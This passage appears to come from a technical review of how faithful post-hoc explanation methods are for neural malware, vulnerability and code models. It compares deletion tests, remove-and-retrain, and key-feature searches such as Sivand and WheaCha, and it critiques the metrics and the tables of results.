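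- VulDeePecker looks for vulnerabilities in snippets of C and C++ code, each 50 tokens long. It reached 90.8% accuracy on a dataset of 39,757 snippets.

Three of the six attribution methods, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, use only the model's inputs and outputs. The other three, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use its internals. LRP passes the output score back through the network and keeps the total constant from layer to layer. The methods' top-ten lists differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker no two methods ranked the same ten tokens highest.

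Their main criterion, descriptive accuracy, is a deletion test:

$$DA_k(x, f) = f(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c$$

Here x₁ to x_k are the k features with the highest scores and c is the original class. Removing a feature meant replacing an instruction with one that does nothing for DAMD, and replacing a token's vector with zeros for VulDeePecker. The table gives the area under the curve as k grows. Lower is better, and a value near 1 means the removals hardly affected the prediction.

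| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

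Integrated Gradients has the best average, but LIME matches it on the vulnerability detector. LEMNA does worse than LIME on all four systems, including the PDF detector, where Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better than random. Both teams used 500 altered copies, but Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA and gave it three linear models instead of six. The smaller number of models is unlikely to explain the reversal, because going from six to four made almost no difference when Guo and colleagues tested it on a function detector. At the least, LEMNA's advantage depends on details of the implementation.

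The poor results of LIME and LEMNA on DAMD are less surprising, because five hundred random copies cannot reveal much about hundreds of thousands of separate instructions. The table has no row for random removal, so SHAP's results are harder to interpret. A score of 0.891 on Drebin+ may be somewhat better than chance or no better.

Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, found a similar ranking in tests on system logs, malware and manipulated images. Methods that work backwards through the network, such as Integrated Gradients, identified relevant features better than LIME and SHAP did. The researchers also warn against relying on quantitative scores alone, since a method can score well and still give high importance to irrelevant features.

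In an example from Warnecke and colleagues, two explanation methods disagree about why VulDeePecker flagged a code snippet as vulnerable. The snippet copies 100 wide characters into a buffer with room for 50 because the size given to `memmove` is wrong. LIME highlights the `memmove` call as the reason for the warning and marks an earlier call, `wmemset`, as evidence against a vulnerability. Integrated Gradients highlights `wmemset`. A programmer would find LIME's explanation more plausible, but that doesn't show that it describes the network better. Testing this requires deleting the tokens each method ranks highest and comparing the network's scores.

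### Short lists, empty lists and changing lists

An analyst can inspect only a few features, so Warnecke and colleagues also measured sparsity. They scaled each explanation's scores to lie between −1 and 1, made a normalised histogram h of the scores, and calculated the "mass around zero":

$$\text{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(x)\,dx, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

Sparsity can be measured by the share of features with scaled scores between −r and r. If this share rises steeply as r increases from 0, the explanation gives most features almost no weight. The area under this curve on VulDeePecker was 0.839 for Integrated Gradients and 0.745 for LIME, but only 0.416 for LEMNA, which pushes neighbouring features towards equal scores and so spreads relevance over many tokens. For one malicious Android app, LRP gave 14 instructions a scaled score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a score that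 high. Sparsity makes an explanation more convenient to read but doesn't show that it is correct, since a method that always highlighted the same few tokens would also be very sparse.

Warnecke and colleagues call an explanation method complete if it gives a usable explanation for every possible input, which is unrelated to the completeness property that makes Integrated Gradients scores add up. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can fail to meet this standard because they learn from how the prediction changes across altered copies of an input, and sometimes it doesn't change. For one benign app, SHAP returned only zeros. In their experiments, a method could sometimes produce a usable explanation if 5% of the copies switched class, but only 31% of the benign apps in the Drebin+ data reached that level. A few features are enough to make an app look malicious, and deleting parts of a harmless app rarely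 adds such features. Deletion tests have the same limitation, so they are more informative about malware verdicts than about benign ones.

Stability means that repeated runs on the same input highlight the same features, whether or not the model uses those features. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP involve no randomness, so they score a perfect 1. On VulDeePecker, the average overlap between the top-ten lists from different runs was 0.411 for LIME, 0.405 for LEMNA and 0.477 for SHAP. Two LIME runs shared only about four of their top ten tokens on average, yet LIME had the best deletion score on this system. One possible explanation is that several groups of tokens can each support the prediction, so different lists may score about equally well.

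### The number of removals as a result

The better of two rankings for the same model is the one that makes the prediction collapse after fewer removals. On Mimicus+, the three methods that use the network's internals achieved the full decline after removing only 25 of the 135 features. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, use a score based directly on this count. They mask the tokens of a text in order of importance until the predicted class changes. If that takes C of the N tokens, then

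$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{C}{N}$$

over all texts. A text whose class never changes counts as if it had needed all N.

A low count is fairly good evidence that the top-ranked features include something the prediction depends on. If the count is high, the ranking may be bad, or the prediction may have several independent grounds. The count is only an upper limit on the smallest number of removals that would change the prediction, because features are removed in ranked order. With the ranking A, C, B, for example, the "A or B" detector needs three removals, although removing A and B would have been enough.

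### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to deletion tests is that they produce off-distribution inputs. Nobody writes C code with the ten most important tokens blanked out, and VulDeePecker's training data contained no such code. If its score falls after the deletion, the cause may be the loss of features it used, or it may be that the input is now unlike its training data.

In a film-review example from Crothers and colleagues' study, a classifier gives a phrase about "beautiful images and solemn words" a 99.1% probability of being positive. Integrated Gradients ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest, and masking all three lowers the probability to 71.7%. Masking two more words, which leaves only "words", raises it to 94.8%. Comprehensiveness, the drop from the original probability, is therefore 0.274 at k = 3 but only 0.043 at k = 5, even though the second input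 contains less of the original evidence. The drop also depends on how words are removed, since deleting the top three words instead of masking them lowers the probability only to 88.0%.

Crothers and colleagues also found that the classifiers' internal representations of masked texts moved away from those of the original texts as masking increased. In the film-review data, where the average text has about 12 tokens, masking two tokens put the representation far outside the training data. Masking a few tokens in longer texts did not have this effect, but many more had to be masked before the predicted class changed.

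Random removal only partly controls for this. A randomly damaged input is also off-distribution, but some positions may confuse a model more than others. In one example, masking the single word "vote" in a news item changed the predicted topic from world news to business. Swapping "vote" for "election", as an attacker might, had the same effect. Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests can resemble adversarial attacks and that "sensitivity to iterative masking" would be a better name for what they measure. The classifier's prediction depended on "vote" in the sense that either replacement changed it, but this does not show that the word carried the meaning the classifier used.

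The choice of replacement for removed features may affect the methods' scores more than their ranking. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, using a mask token lowered the comprehensiveness of one SHAP variant from 0.664 to 0.598 and that of KernelSHAP from 0.658 to 0.584, but both still scored higher than single-feature deletion and random removal. This gives some support for comparing methods this way, but the evidence comes from text, where models have often been trained with mask tokens. It may not carry over to a malware detector, which has not been trained on files with half their features set to zero.

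### Why the scores do not transfer between models

A model with better deletion scores is not necessarily more explainable than another. Crothers and colleagues tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, each trained on four text-classification tasks. They used Integrated Gradients for both models on every task. In classifying Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, the two models were almost equally accurate, but their fidelity scores were far apart.

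| Wikipedia comments | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 (accuracy averaged over classes) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Texts whose class never changed | 9.0% | 86.0% |

About 91% of these comments are not toxic. Removing words from a polite comment should not make it offensive, so RoBERTa's unchanged prediction is arguably correct, but the fidelity score penalises it. The same would apply to a malware detector that keeps classifying a harmless app as harmless as its permissions are removed. Crothers and colleagues accept masking tests for comparing explanations of one model, but advise against using them to compare models.

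Warnecke and colleagues' table can therefore be used to compare explanation methods on the same detector, but not to compare a method's scores across detectors. Integrated Gradients scores 0.206 on the PDF detector and 0.574 on the vulnerability detector, but this does not mean its explanations of the PDF detector are more faithful, because the detectors have different inputs and respond differently when features are set to zero.

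### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known reply to the off-distribution objection, a test for image classifiers called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how far its accuracy falls. This drop is again compared with the drop from removing random features. Because the new model has seen blanked-out inputs during training, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy.

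However, the retrained model may use different features from the original. Suppose that features A and B always occur together in the training data and that the detector uses only A. A correct explanation highlights A, and deleting A from an app changes the detector's verdict. But if ROAR deletes A from every app, the new detector can learn to use B and be just as accurate. The correct explanation then scores no better than one that highlighted an irrelevant feature. ROAR measures whether the remaining features can replace the deleted ones, which depends mostly on the data. This problem would be common with byte statistics that overlap as much as those in the Windows malware datasets.

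Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) adapted ROAR to text and handled redundancy by removing tokens in rounds. After each retraining, they recalculate the attributions and remove the next most important tokens, so B would be removed in the second round. However, each round explains a new model, which takes the test further from the model in use.

Retraining can also err in the other direction. If an attribution method tends to highlight early tokens in vulnerable code and late tokens in safe code, the positions of the blanks reveal the label. The new model can learn from these positions and stay accurate even if the removed tokens were vital. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since testing six methods at five levels of removal requires 30 training runs per system, before any repeats. It can still be useful for code models (WheaCha, a method for finding key-feature sets, uses it as a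 check), but it cannot replace tests on the original model.

Guo and colleagues avoided some of these problems by retraining the function detectors. For each mistake, they took the five features to which LEMNA attributed it, replaced them with random values in a few new training samples, and retrained. At the highest optimisation level, missed function starts fell from 83 to 15 and false alarms from 41 to 39. We would expect this improvement if those features had caused the errors, because randomising them breaks their link with the wrong answer. But extra training on examples close to the mistakes might also have helped by itself. Randomising five other features in the same samples could separate the two explanations.

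### Transformer models of code in 2026

Most of these results come from networks of a few layers or from models of ordinary text. Roy, Roy and Roy (2026) applied the tests to transformers for source code, the family that includes CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. Their paper, *How Faithful Are Post-hoc Explanations for Transformer-Based Software Models?*, was presented at the EASE software-engineering conference in June 2026. It introduces CoScoreX, an attribution method that scores each token through comparisons with semantically similar code and with code of the opposite class. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for CoScoreX and six established explainers on four transformer models, and used statistical tests to check whether the differences were consistent.

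CoScoreX was competitive with the established methods, and its results were stable across models and tasks. It did particularly well on sufficiency, finding small sets of tokens that preserved the prediction. This result is more modest than LEMNA's reported superiority to LIME and probably more believable, although in both cases the method's inventors ran the comparison. The study's weaknesses, according to Roy and colleagues, include the limited scope of masking-based metrics, the method's dependence on embeddings (the vectors that represent code inside the model), and the similarity of the datasets.

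Good sufficiency means that the chosen tokens are enough to preserve the model's prediction when everything else is masked. The model may still have used other tokens in the original code. For example, the "A or B" detector uses both A and B when both are present, even though A alone is enough. A small sufficient set is stronger evidence that the model used those tokens if removing them also changes the prediction, and stronger still if no smaller set is sufficient.

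## How few tokens does a code model need to make its prediction?

Researchers can look for a small set of tokens that is sufficient for the model's prediction without computing attribution scores. They delete parts of the input as long as the prediction stays the same, then count the tokens that remain. *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021) introduced Sivand, a tool that does this for code models.

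In one example, code2vec correctly names an Android method `onCreate`. The method calls the parent class's `onCreate` and then sets up the screen with `setContentView`. A programmer could give either call as a reason for the name. Sivand cut the method down to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`, and code2vec still gave the right name a probability of 0.79. The first `onCreate` is the name the model has to predict, so the call in the body is the only real clue left. Sivand removed everything specific to Android, as well as the word `super`, which marks the call as one to the parent class.

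Sivand uses delta debugging, an algorithm that software engineers developed to shrink inputs that make a program fail:

1. Split the program into n parts, starting with two.
2. Run the model on each part alone. If a part preserves the prediction, discard the rest and start again with that part.
3. If none does, run the model on the program without each part in turn. If one of these versions preserves the prediction, continue with it.
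4. If that fails too, split the program more finely and repeat, down to single tokens.

The result is "1-minimal", meaning that deleting any one of the remaining tokens would change the prediction. Deleting several at once may still produce a smaller fragment with the same prediction.

| Model | Task | Average share of removable tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec | Name a Java method | 62.4% |
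| code2seq | Name a Java method | 61.2% |
| Recurrent network | Find a misused variable in Python | 93.6% |
| Transformer | Find a misused variable in Python | 89.4% |

The shares are not comparable between the two tasks. The naming models accept only code that parses, so some punctuation always has to stay. In the variable task, Sivand had to keep every variable, and the table counts only the other tokens. Wrong predictions needed no more code than right ones: the average reduction was 64.8% for wrong predictions and 62.9% for right ones. Rabin and colleagues conclude that these models often rely on a few simple syntactic clues and make little use of the function as a whole.

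### What survives depends on what may go

In *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022), Perses, a reduction tool that follows the grammar of the language, removed about 20% more tokens on average than delta debugging and took about half the time. Perses deletes whole branches of the syntax tree, so it produces only valid programs. Only around 10% of delta debugging's candidates were valid, according to an earlier version of the work, *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, 2022).

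The 2022 study also looked for tokens that a model needs across programs to predict a given name. For each of the ten most common method names, the researchers reduced a set of correctly named methods and listed the tokens that survived in at least half of them. For code2seq and the name `main`, these were `void`, `String` and `args`. For `init`, the list contained only `void`, and for `get` it was empty. A Java method needs a return type, so `void` may survive only because the grammar requires it.

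To see whether the listed tokens mattered in complete programs, Rabin and colleagues renamed one variable at a time to `var`. This changed code2seq's prediction in 14.1% of cases across all variables and in 37.9% of cases for variables on the list. The listed variables therefore matter more than the average variable, but renaming one usually left the prediction unchanged.

Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) set stricter rules for vulnerability detectors in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*. They accepted only fragments that compiled and had no new bugs from the deletions. The average reduction was 39–46%. Some programs did not shrink at all, but often for reasons unrelated to the detector. For one network and dataset, 89% of the irreducible programs used Windows headers, which would not compile on the researchers' Linux machines.

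Suneja and colleagues then checked whether the fragment still contained the original bug. On a synthetic dataset of buffer overflows, three neural networks flagged 95–100% of the vulnerable functions. The rate falls to 58–63% if a detection counts only when the bug survives the reduction. On functions from real projects, the drop was smaller, from 55–70% to 46–61%. In one case, a network still classified the code as vulnerable after the reduction had deleted the assignment that caused the overflow.

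The researchers take such cases as signs that the networks learned something other than the vulnerability. The cases do show that the network raises false alarms on code without the bug, but it may still have used the bug in the original function. If a detector flags code that contains either the bug or an accidental clue, the reduction may delete the bug and keep the clue, even though the detector uses both.

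### Sufficient code that the model can do without

Sivand tests only whether a fragment is enough for the prediction, and *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) argues that this can produce the wrong explanation. Its main example uses seq-GNN, a graph-based network that names methods. The network assigns a probability of 74.3% to the name `addItem` for a short method that inserts an item into a list and then logs the message "Add item;".

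seq-GNN can predict `addItem` from the log statement alone. But when Wang and colleagues removed that statement from the complete method, the probabilities of the five most likely names barely changed. A search for sufficient code could therefore return the log statement as the explanation, even though the model gives the same answer without it. Wang and colleagues report that this usually happens with Sivand, since removing its fragments from the original programs almost never changed the prediction.

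Looking only for necessary code has the opposite weakness, because it can miss some of the code the model uses. Cito, Dillig and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, search for the smallest edit to a program that changes the model's prediction. If a detector follows the rule "A and B", removing A is enough to change its output, so the smallest edit does not touch B.

Wang and colleagues require both properties. They call the key-feature set "wheat" and the rest of the program "chaff". If M is the model and P the program, the key-feature set W has to meet four conditions:

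- **Constituent:** W consists of tokens from P in their original order.
- **Sufficient:** M(W) = M(P), so the model makes the same prediction from W alone.
- **Necessary:** M(P∖W) ≠ M(P), so the prediction changes when W is removed.
- **Minimum:** no shorter sequence of tokens meets the other three conditions.

Without the last condition, the whole program would count as an explanation of the prediction. Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that a key-feature set always exists. They start from the complete method body, which they take to be both sufficient and necessary, and reason that a finite program must have a shortest part with these properties. The proof assumes that emptying the body changes the prediction, which may not always be true. In one of Sivand's examples, code2vec still predicted `main` for `void f(String args) {}`.

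### Reduce and Mutate on the addItem method

A program of n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets of tokens, too many to test except in the shortest methods. Wang and colleagues' tool, HuoYan, first finds the smallest group of statements that is sufficient and necessary for the prediction (the Reduce step), then trims the expressions inside those statements (the Mutate step).

Reduce begins with single statements. For the `addItem` method the results were:

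| Statement | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `List<Obj> mItems = retQueue();` | Fetches the list | Not sufficient |
| `if (position > mItems.size()) return;` | Stops if the position is out of range | Neither part is sufficient |
| `mItems.add(position, genItem());` | Inserts a new item | Sufficient and necessary |
| `notifyItemInserted(position);` | Reports the insertion | Fails at least one condition |
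| `log("Add item;");` | Writes the log message | Sufficient but not necessary |

One statement meets both conditions, so Reduce stops there. If none had, it would have tried pairs of statements and then groups of three. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the length of the method, but in more than a million programs HuoYan never needed a group larger than three. The average time per program was under 20 seconds for every model, including the model's prediction time.

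Mutate then works through the parts of `mItems.add(position, genItem())`:

1. Without `mItems`, the model no longer predicts `addItem`. Replacing it with a word that the model has never seen doesn't work either, so `mItems` stays.
2. The same is true of `add`.
3. Without `position`, the expression is still sufficient and necessary, so `position` goes.
4. Without `genItem()`, the remaining expression again meets both conditions, so that goes too.

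This leaves `mItems.add()`. Removing it from the complete method changes the prediction to `retQueue`. HuoYan repeats the pass until it can't remove anything else, because one removal sometimes makes another possible.

Replacing a word with an unknown one can show whether the model uses an expression's wording or only its form. If `foo.bar` is sufficient for the prediction and `foo` is not, the prediction may depend on the name `bar`, or only on the fact that the code reads some field of `foo`. Testing `foo` with an unknown field name distinguishes the two.

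Removing a set of tokens from the middle of an expression can leave code that no programmer would write. When HuoYan removes `mItems.add()` from the `addItem` method, the arguments `position` and `genItem()` no longer have a call to belong to, so the tool attaches them to the method body as separate statements. The necessity test therefore uses unnatural input, just as the sufficiency test does.

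### Why delta debugging gets stuck

Delta debugging performs badly on the same method. Wang and colleagues ran it with their own two conditions, sufficiency and necessity, and it stopped at a fragment with five tokens: `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add` and `position`. It missed the smaller answer, `mItems` and `add`, which that fragment contains.

| Tokens kept | Does the model still predict `addItem`? |
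|---|---|
| `size`, `return`, `mItems`, `add`, `position` | Yes |
| All of these except `size` | No |
| All except `return` | No |
| All except `mItems` | No |
| All except `add` | No |
| All except `position` | No |
| `mItems`, `add` | Yes |

To get from five tokens to two, the algorithm would have to delete `size`, `return` and `position` together, but those three tokens never form one of its parts. It could delete them one at a time if the model were monotonic, meaning that if a fragment is sufficient and necessary, every larger fragment containing it is too. Deleting `size` would then preserve the prediction, because the remaining code would still contain `mItems.add`. But seq-GNN, like neural networks in general, is not monotonic.

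Sivand's `onCreate` example shows a milder case of the same behaviour. During the reduction, code2vec's probability for the correct name fell from 1.0 to 0.46, then rose to 0.86 after further deletions.

HuoYan is less vulnerable to this because it starts with single statements and adds more only when needed. At the Mutate stage, the surplus code comes from the same statement as the key tokens and is less likely to change the prediction. The models usually behave this way, but there is no guarantee that they will.

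The stalled search also shows how weak this kind of sufficiency is. Under the stricter definition from Mothilal and Tan's work, `mItems.add` would have to guarantee the prediction. It does not, because the model predicts a different name when the input contains only `mItems.add`, `return` and `position`.

### Six to ten tokens

Wang and colleagues applied HuoYan to four models. Both code2vec and seq-GNN name Java methods, GGNN finds misused variables in C# programs, and CodeBERT writes short descriptions of Java code. The HuoYan and delta debugging columns give the average number of tokens in the sets each method found.

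| Model and data | HuoYan | Delta debugging | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, Java-small | 8.53 | 14.21 | 59.27% | 40.73% | – |
| code2vec, Java-med | 9.91 | 17.13 | 51.34% | 48.66% | – |
| code2vec, Java-large | 9.58 | 16.24 | 50.22% | 49.78% | – |
| seq-GNN, Java-small | 6.74 | 12.30 | 77.60% | 21.73% | 0.67% |
| seq-GNN, Java-med | 6.79 | 14.84 | 64.39% | 32.96% | 2.65% |
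| seq-GNN, Java-large | 5.66 | 10.04 | 71.25% | 26.24% | 2.51% |
| GGNN, C# | 6.81 | 14.22 | 53.39% | 46.12% | 0.49% |
| CodeBERT, CodeSearchNet | 6.78 | 13.63 | 49.17% | 50.83% | – |

HuoYan found a smaller set of tokens than delta debugging for over 91% of the test programs and a set of the same size for the rest. The average set size hardly depends on how much training data a model had. code2vec needs more tokens than the other models, perhaps because its features are paths between two leaves of the syntax tree, so a single identifier gives it less information.

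The last three columns classify the sets by content. A lexical set contains only single identifiers. For a sorting method, the set was the variable name `swapped`. A syntactic set contains at least one larger expression, such as the loop `while (!done)` in a method called `checkDone`. The semantic category applies only to seq-GNN and GGNN, whose inputs include extra links between tokens, such as a link from a variable to the place where the program last wrote to it. A set is semantic if it no longer meets the conditions when these links are removed.

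At most 2.65% of the sets were semantic. This is disappointing because the designers of these two models added the links to convey how data moves through a program. But these sets are small, and a seven-token fragment has few places for such links. Requiring the shortest possible set also favours explanations without them. The links could also have influenced what the models learned in training without being needed in the final fragment.

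The abstract of the published version, which appears in the programme of a conference on programming languages (SPLASH, 2023), describes the sets more cautiously as "predominantly" lexical or syntactic. It also reports that people who saw WheaCha's explanations were far better at spotting faulty models than people who saw Sivand's. The faults included mislabelled training data and accidental correlations that the model had learned.

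HuoYan does not guarantee that its sets are as small as possible, so Wang and colleagues checked by brute force. For 79,208 programs, they tested every sequence of tokens up to the length of the set HuoYan had found, and never found a smaller set. The search took almost three months. To make it feasible, they chose methods that were short or had small sets, so the check covers the easier cases. It included code2vec, seq-GNN and two other models, but not GGNN or CodeBERT. The sets in this check contained up to 17 tokens, although they report elsewhere in the paper that none exceeded 15.

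### Are the fragments fair inputs?

All of these searches run models on code unlike anything in their training data. Wang and colleagues tested how much this matters with a variation on ROAR, the remove-and-retrain method. They made reduced fragments from the training programs and gave each fragment its original program's label. Two people, from a group of 458 students and 84 professional developers, then judged whether the label suited the fragment. If both agreed that it did, the fragment kept the label. Otherwise, it received a new label that did not occur in the original data. For Java-small, this added about 337,000 fragments to 665,000 programs.

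They retrained the models on the enlarged datasets, which made no real difference to accuracy, and repeated the search. The table gives the share of test programs whose set was exactly the same as before.

| | code2vec, Java-small | code2vec, Java-med | seq-GNN, Java-small | seq-GNN, Java-med | GGNN | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WheaCha | 92.5% | 96.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
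| Sivand | 46.2% | 37.8% | 44.9% | 41.2% | 38.4% | 41.9% |

If WheaCha's sets had been accidents of unfamiliar input, many of them should have changed once retraining had made fragments familiar. The lack of such a change is good evidence against the simplest version of the off-distribution objection, but it isn't conclusive. Retraining taught the models to recognise a label from a small fragment, and the fragments came from the procedure being tested, so retraining could have strengthened the clues that HuoYan had already found.

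Wang and colleagues attribute Sivand's poor result to the unfamiliar inputs, but there is another possible reason. A program may contain many fragments that are each sufficient for the prediction, and a slight change in the model can lead the search to a different one even if the model treats the complete program as it did before. In that case, the explanations are unstable, but retraining provides little evidence about whether the fragments were fair inputs.

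### Redundant clues and ties

The toy detector shows why the size of a key-feature set can differ from the number of tokens the model uses, though the two are easy to confuse. In the table, the app has every feature named in the rule, and removing a feature sets it to absent.

| Rule | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest removal that changes the prediction | Key-feature set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {A, B} | {A} or {B} | {A, B} |
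| A or B | {A} or {B} | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| (A and B) or C | {C} | {A, C} or {B, C} | {A, C} or {B, C} |

Under "A or B", the key-feature set must contain both features, because removing only one leaves the prediction unchanged. With ten interchangeable clues, it would contain all ten, although the detector would make the same prediction with any one of them. A large set can therefore mean either that the model needs a lot of evidence or that the program contains the same evidence many times. The first two rules also have the same key-feature set, so this method, like the Shapley value, cannot tell them apart. To do that, an analyst would also have to test A and B separately.

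In a monotonic model, removing a set changes the prediction only if the set includes something from every fragment that would be sufficient alone. The small sets that HuoYan found would then mean that few independent clues supported each prediction. The `addItem` method doesn't fit this pattern. Its log statement is sufficient alone, yet removing `mItems.add()` changes the prediction to `retQueue` even though the log statement remains. The complete method also supports other names, and the log message is apparently too weak a clue to outweigh that support.

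The third rule, "(A and B) or C", has two equally small key-feature sets, {A, C} and {B, C}. Each set leaves out A or B, although the detector uses both. The one that remains has no effect by itself and is included only because removing it breaks "A and B". HuoYan reports one smallest set, and the brute-force check looked for smaller sets without reporting how often there was another of the same size. A reader who sees only `mItems.add()` therefore cannot know whether there was an equally short alternative.

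Several fragments of the same program can each be enough for a real model to make the same prediction. In an example from the 2022 study by Rabin and colleagues, code2seq predicted the name `main` for a method. Deleting characters left a fragment with the identifier `Main` in the body, deleting tokens left one with the argument `args`, and Perses left only the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues present these as complementary explanations, which seems right as long as nobody treats any one of them as the model's reason.

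The count also depends on checking only whether the model's top prediction changes. Suppose deleting a token lowers the probability of `addItem` from 74% to 40%, but `addItem` remains the top prediction. HuoYan would drop the token from the set, even though the token was responsible for nearly half of the model's confidence. Some features also don't correspond to particular tokens. Rabin and colleagues note that if a model relied on the number of lines in a program, reduction might leave a large fragment that revealed little about what the model was using.

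A key-feature set is therefore better evidence about a prediction than an untested ranking, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the rest of the program. This limitation matters when researchers use the sets as an answer key for attribution methods, as Wang and colleagues later do.

### Code language models in 2025 and 2026

The four models in the WheaCha experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and some were not very accurate. The version of code2vec that Wang and colleagues trained had an F1 score of 18.4 out of 100 on Java-small. A model that has learned little may well depend on a few names, but a more accurate model might not.

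Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, come closest to a recent follow-up. Their method, CodeQ, appeared at the ICSE software-engineering conference in April 2026. It explains models that generate code one token at a time, so each new token is a separate prediction. CodeQ starts with no context at all and adds one earlier token at a time, always choosing the one that makes the target most likely:

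$$r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} \cup \Bigl\{\arg\max_{j \notin r^{(k)}} P\bigl(w_t \mid w_{r^{(k)} \cup \{j\}}\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

Here w_t is the token to explain, and r⁽ᵏ⁾ is the set of earlier tokens chosen after k steps. The search ends when the chosen tokens are enough for the model to predict w_t.

This greedy search comes from Vafa and colleagues' *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021), which states that the method assumes the model can make sensible predictions from incomplete input. In CodeQ, Khati and colleagues try to meet this assumption by fine-tuning the model on text with randomly missing words before explaining it. Incomplete input is then less unfamiliar to the model, but the explanations describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

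The study examined codeparrot-small, a 110-million-parameter model that completed Python code, and BART-large, a 400-million-parameter model that wrote Java tests. In codeparrot-small's explanations, structural tokens and identifiers were very common, and tokens from program logic were rare. For prompts with a method signature and part of its body, an average run selected about 69,000 structural tokens, compared with 328 from conditionals and 261 from loops. This resembles WheaCha's finding that simple clues dominate. But the totals are not adjusted for how often each kind of token occurs in the prompts, and code contains far more indentation and names than loop keywords.

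Khati and colleagues also found, however, that individual tokens had very little influence, with median probabilities below 0.012. They infer that the model's predictions come from the context as a whole and not from a few decisive tokens. CodeQ also tests only sufficiency, so its sets could include tokens the model doesn't need, like the log statement. It is therefore not a replication of WheaCha's count, and its two models are tiny compared with the systems programmers use in 2026. The averages of six to ten tokens are still established only for code2vec, seq-GNN, GGNN and CodeBERT.

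Repeating the count on a current system would take some redesign. CodeQ fine-tunes the model, which requires its weights and rules out closed models. Reduce and Mutate use only the model's outputs, but they require a single answer that either changes or stays the same. When a model writes a whole function, many different outputs can be equally correct, so researchers would first have to decide which ones count as the same prediction.

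## Do attribution methods find the features a model is known to use?

Wang and colleagues tested three attribution methods against their key-feature sets: Integrated Gradients, SHAP and attention weights. For each program, they checked whether the features with scores in the top N% included every key feature. The first three rows of the table give the percentage of programs that passed this test for code2vec.

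| | Top 10% | Top 30% | Top 50% | Top 70% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 8.2 | 11.4 | 13.9 | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| SHAP | 4.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 55.2 |
| Attention | 52.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| Random ranking (estimate) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 43.0 |

The results for seq-GNN, GGNN and CodeBERT were similar. At 90%, Integrated Gradients covered the set in 23–30% of their programs, SHAP in 61–74% and attention in 60–63%.

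The paper doesn't report a chance level, so the last row is an estimate. In the sample that Wang and colleagues checked by brute force, code2vec's key-feature sets had a median of eight tokens. The probability that a random ranking places all eight in the top half is about (½)⁸, or 0.4%, and the probability that it places them all in the top 90% is about 0.9⁸, or 43%. Integrated Gradients therefore scores well above chance for the top 50% and below chance for the top 90%.

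This is an approximation. Two tokens can't share a place in a ranking, which lowers the chance level in short programs (to 39% at the 90% mark for a program of 40 tokens). The sets also range from 2 to 17 tokens, and small ones are much easier to cover by chance. Even if nearly half of them had only two tokens, though, a random ranking would cover fewer than 13% of the sets at the 50% mark. Integrated Gradients would still do better than that, but SHAP might not. At the 90% mark, the same approximation gives a chance level of at least 37% for sets that average 9.4 tokens, as these do, so the shortfall of Integrated Gradients is probably real.

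Integrated Gradients therefore put at least one key token in the bottom tenth in 72% of programs. The signs of the scores may partly explain this. If Wang and colleagues ranked tokens by signed score, a token that counts against the prediction would rank below tokens that have no effect.

Attention's success should also be treated with caution. Eight tokens fit into the top 10% only if a program has at least 80 tokens, but the methods in the brute-force sample had a median of five statements. However, code2vec assigns attention weights to paths, each with a token at both ends, so the top 10% of paths could include far more than 10% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they matched paths to tokens. If they counted every token on a highly weighted path, the chance level for attention would be much higher than the table suggests.

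Two of the paper's tables also cover different models. Wang and colleagues write that they compared the attribution methods only on the 79,208 programs from the brute-force check. Those programs belong to code2vec, code2seq, seq-GNN and a model listed as "extreme", but the attribution results are for code2vec, seq-GNN, GGNN and CodeBERT. The answer key for GGNN and CodeBERT may therefore be less reliable.

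### When a miss is not an error

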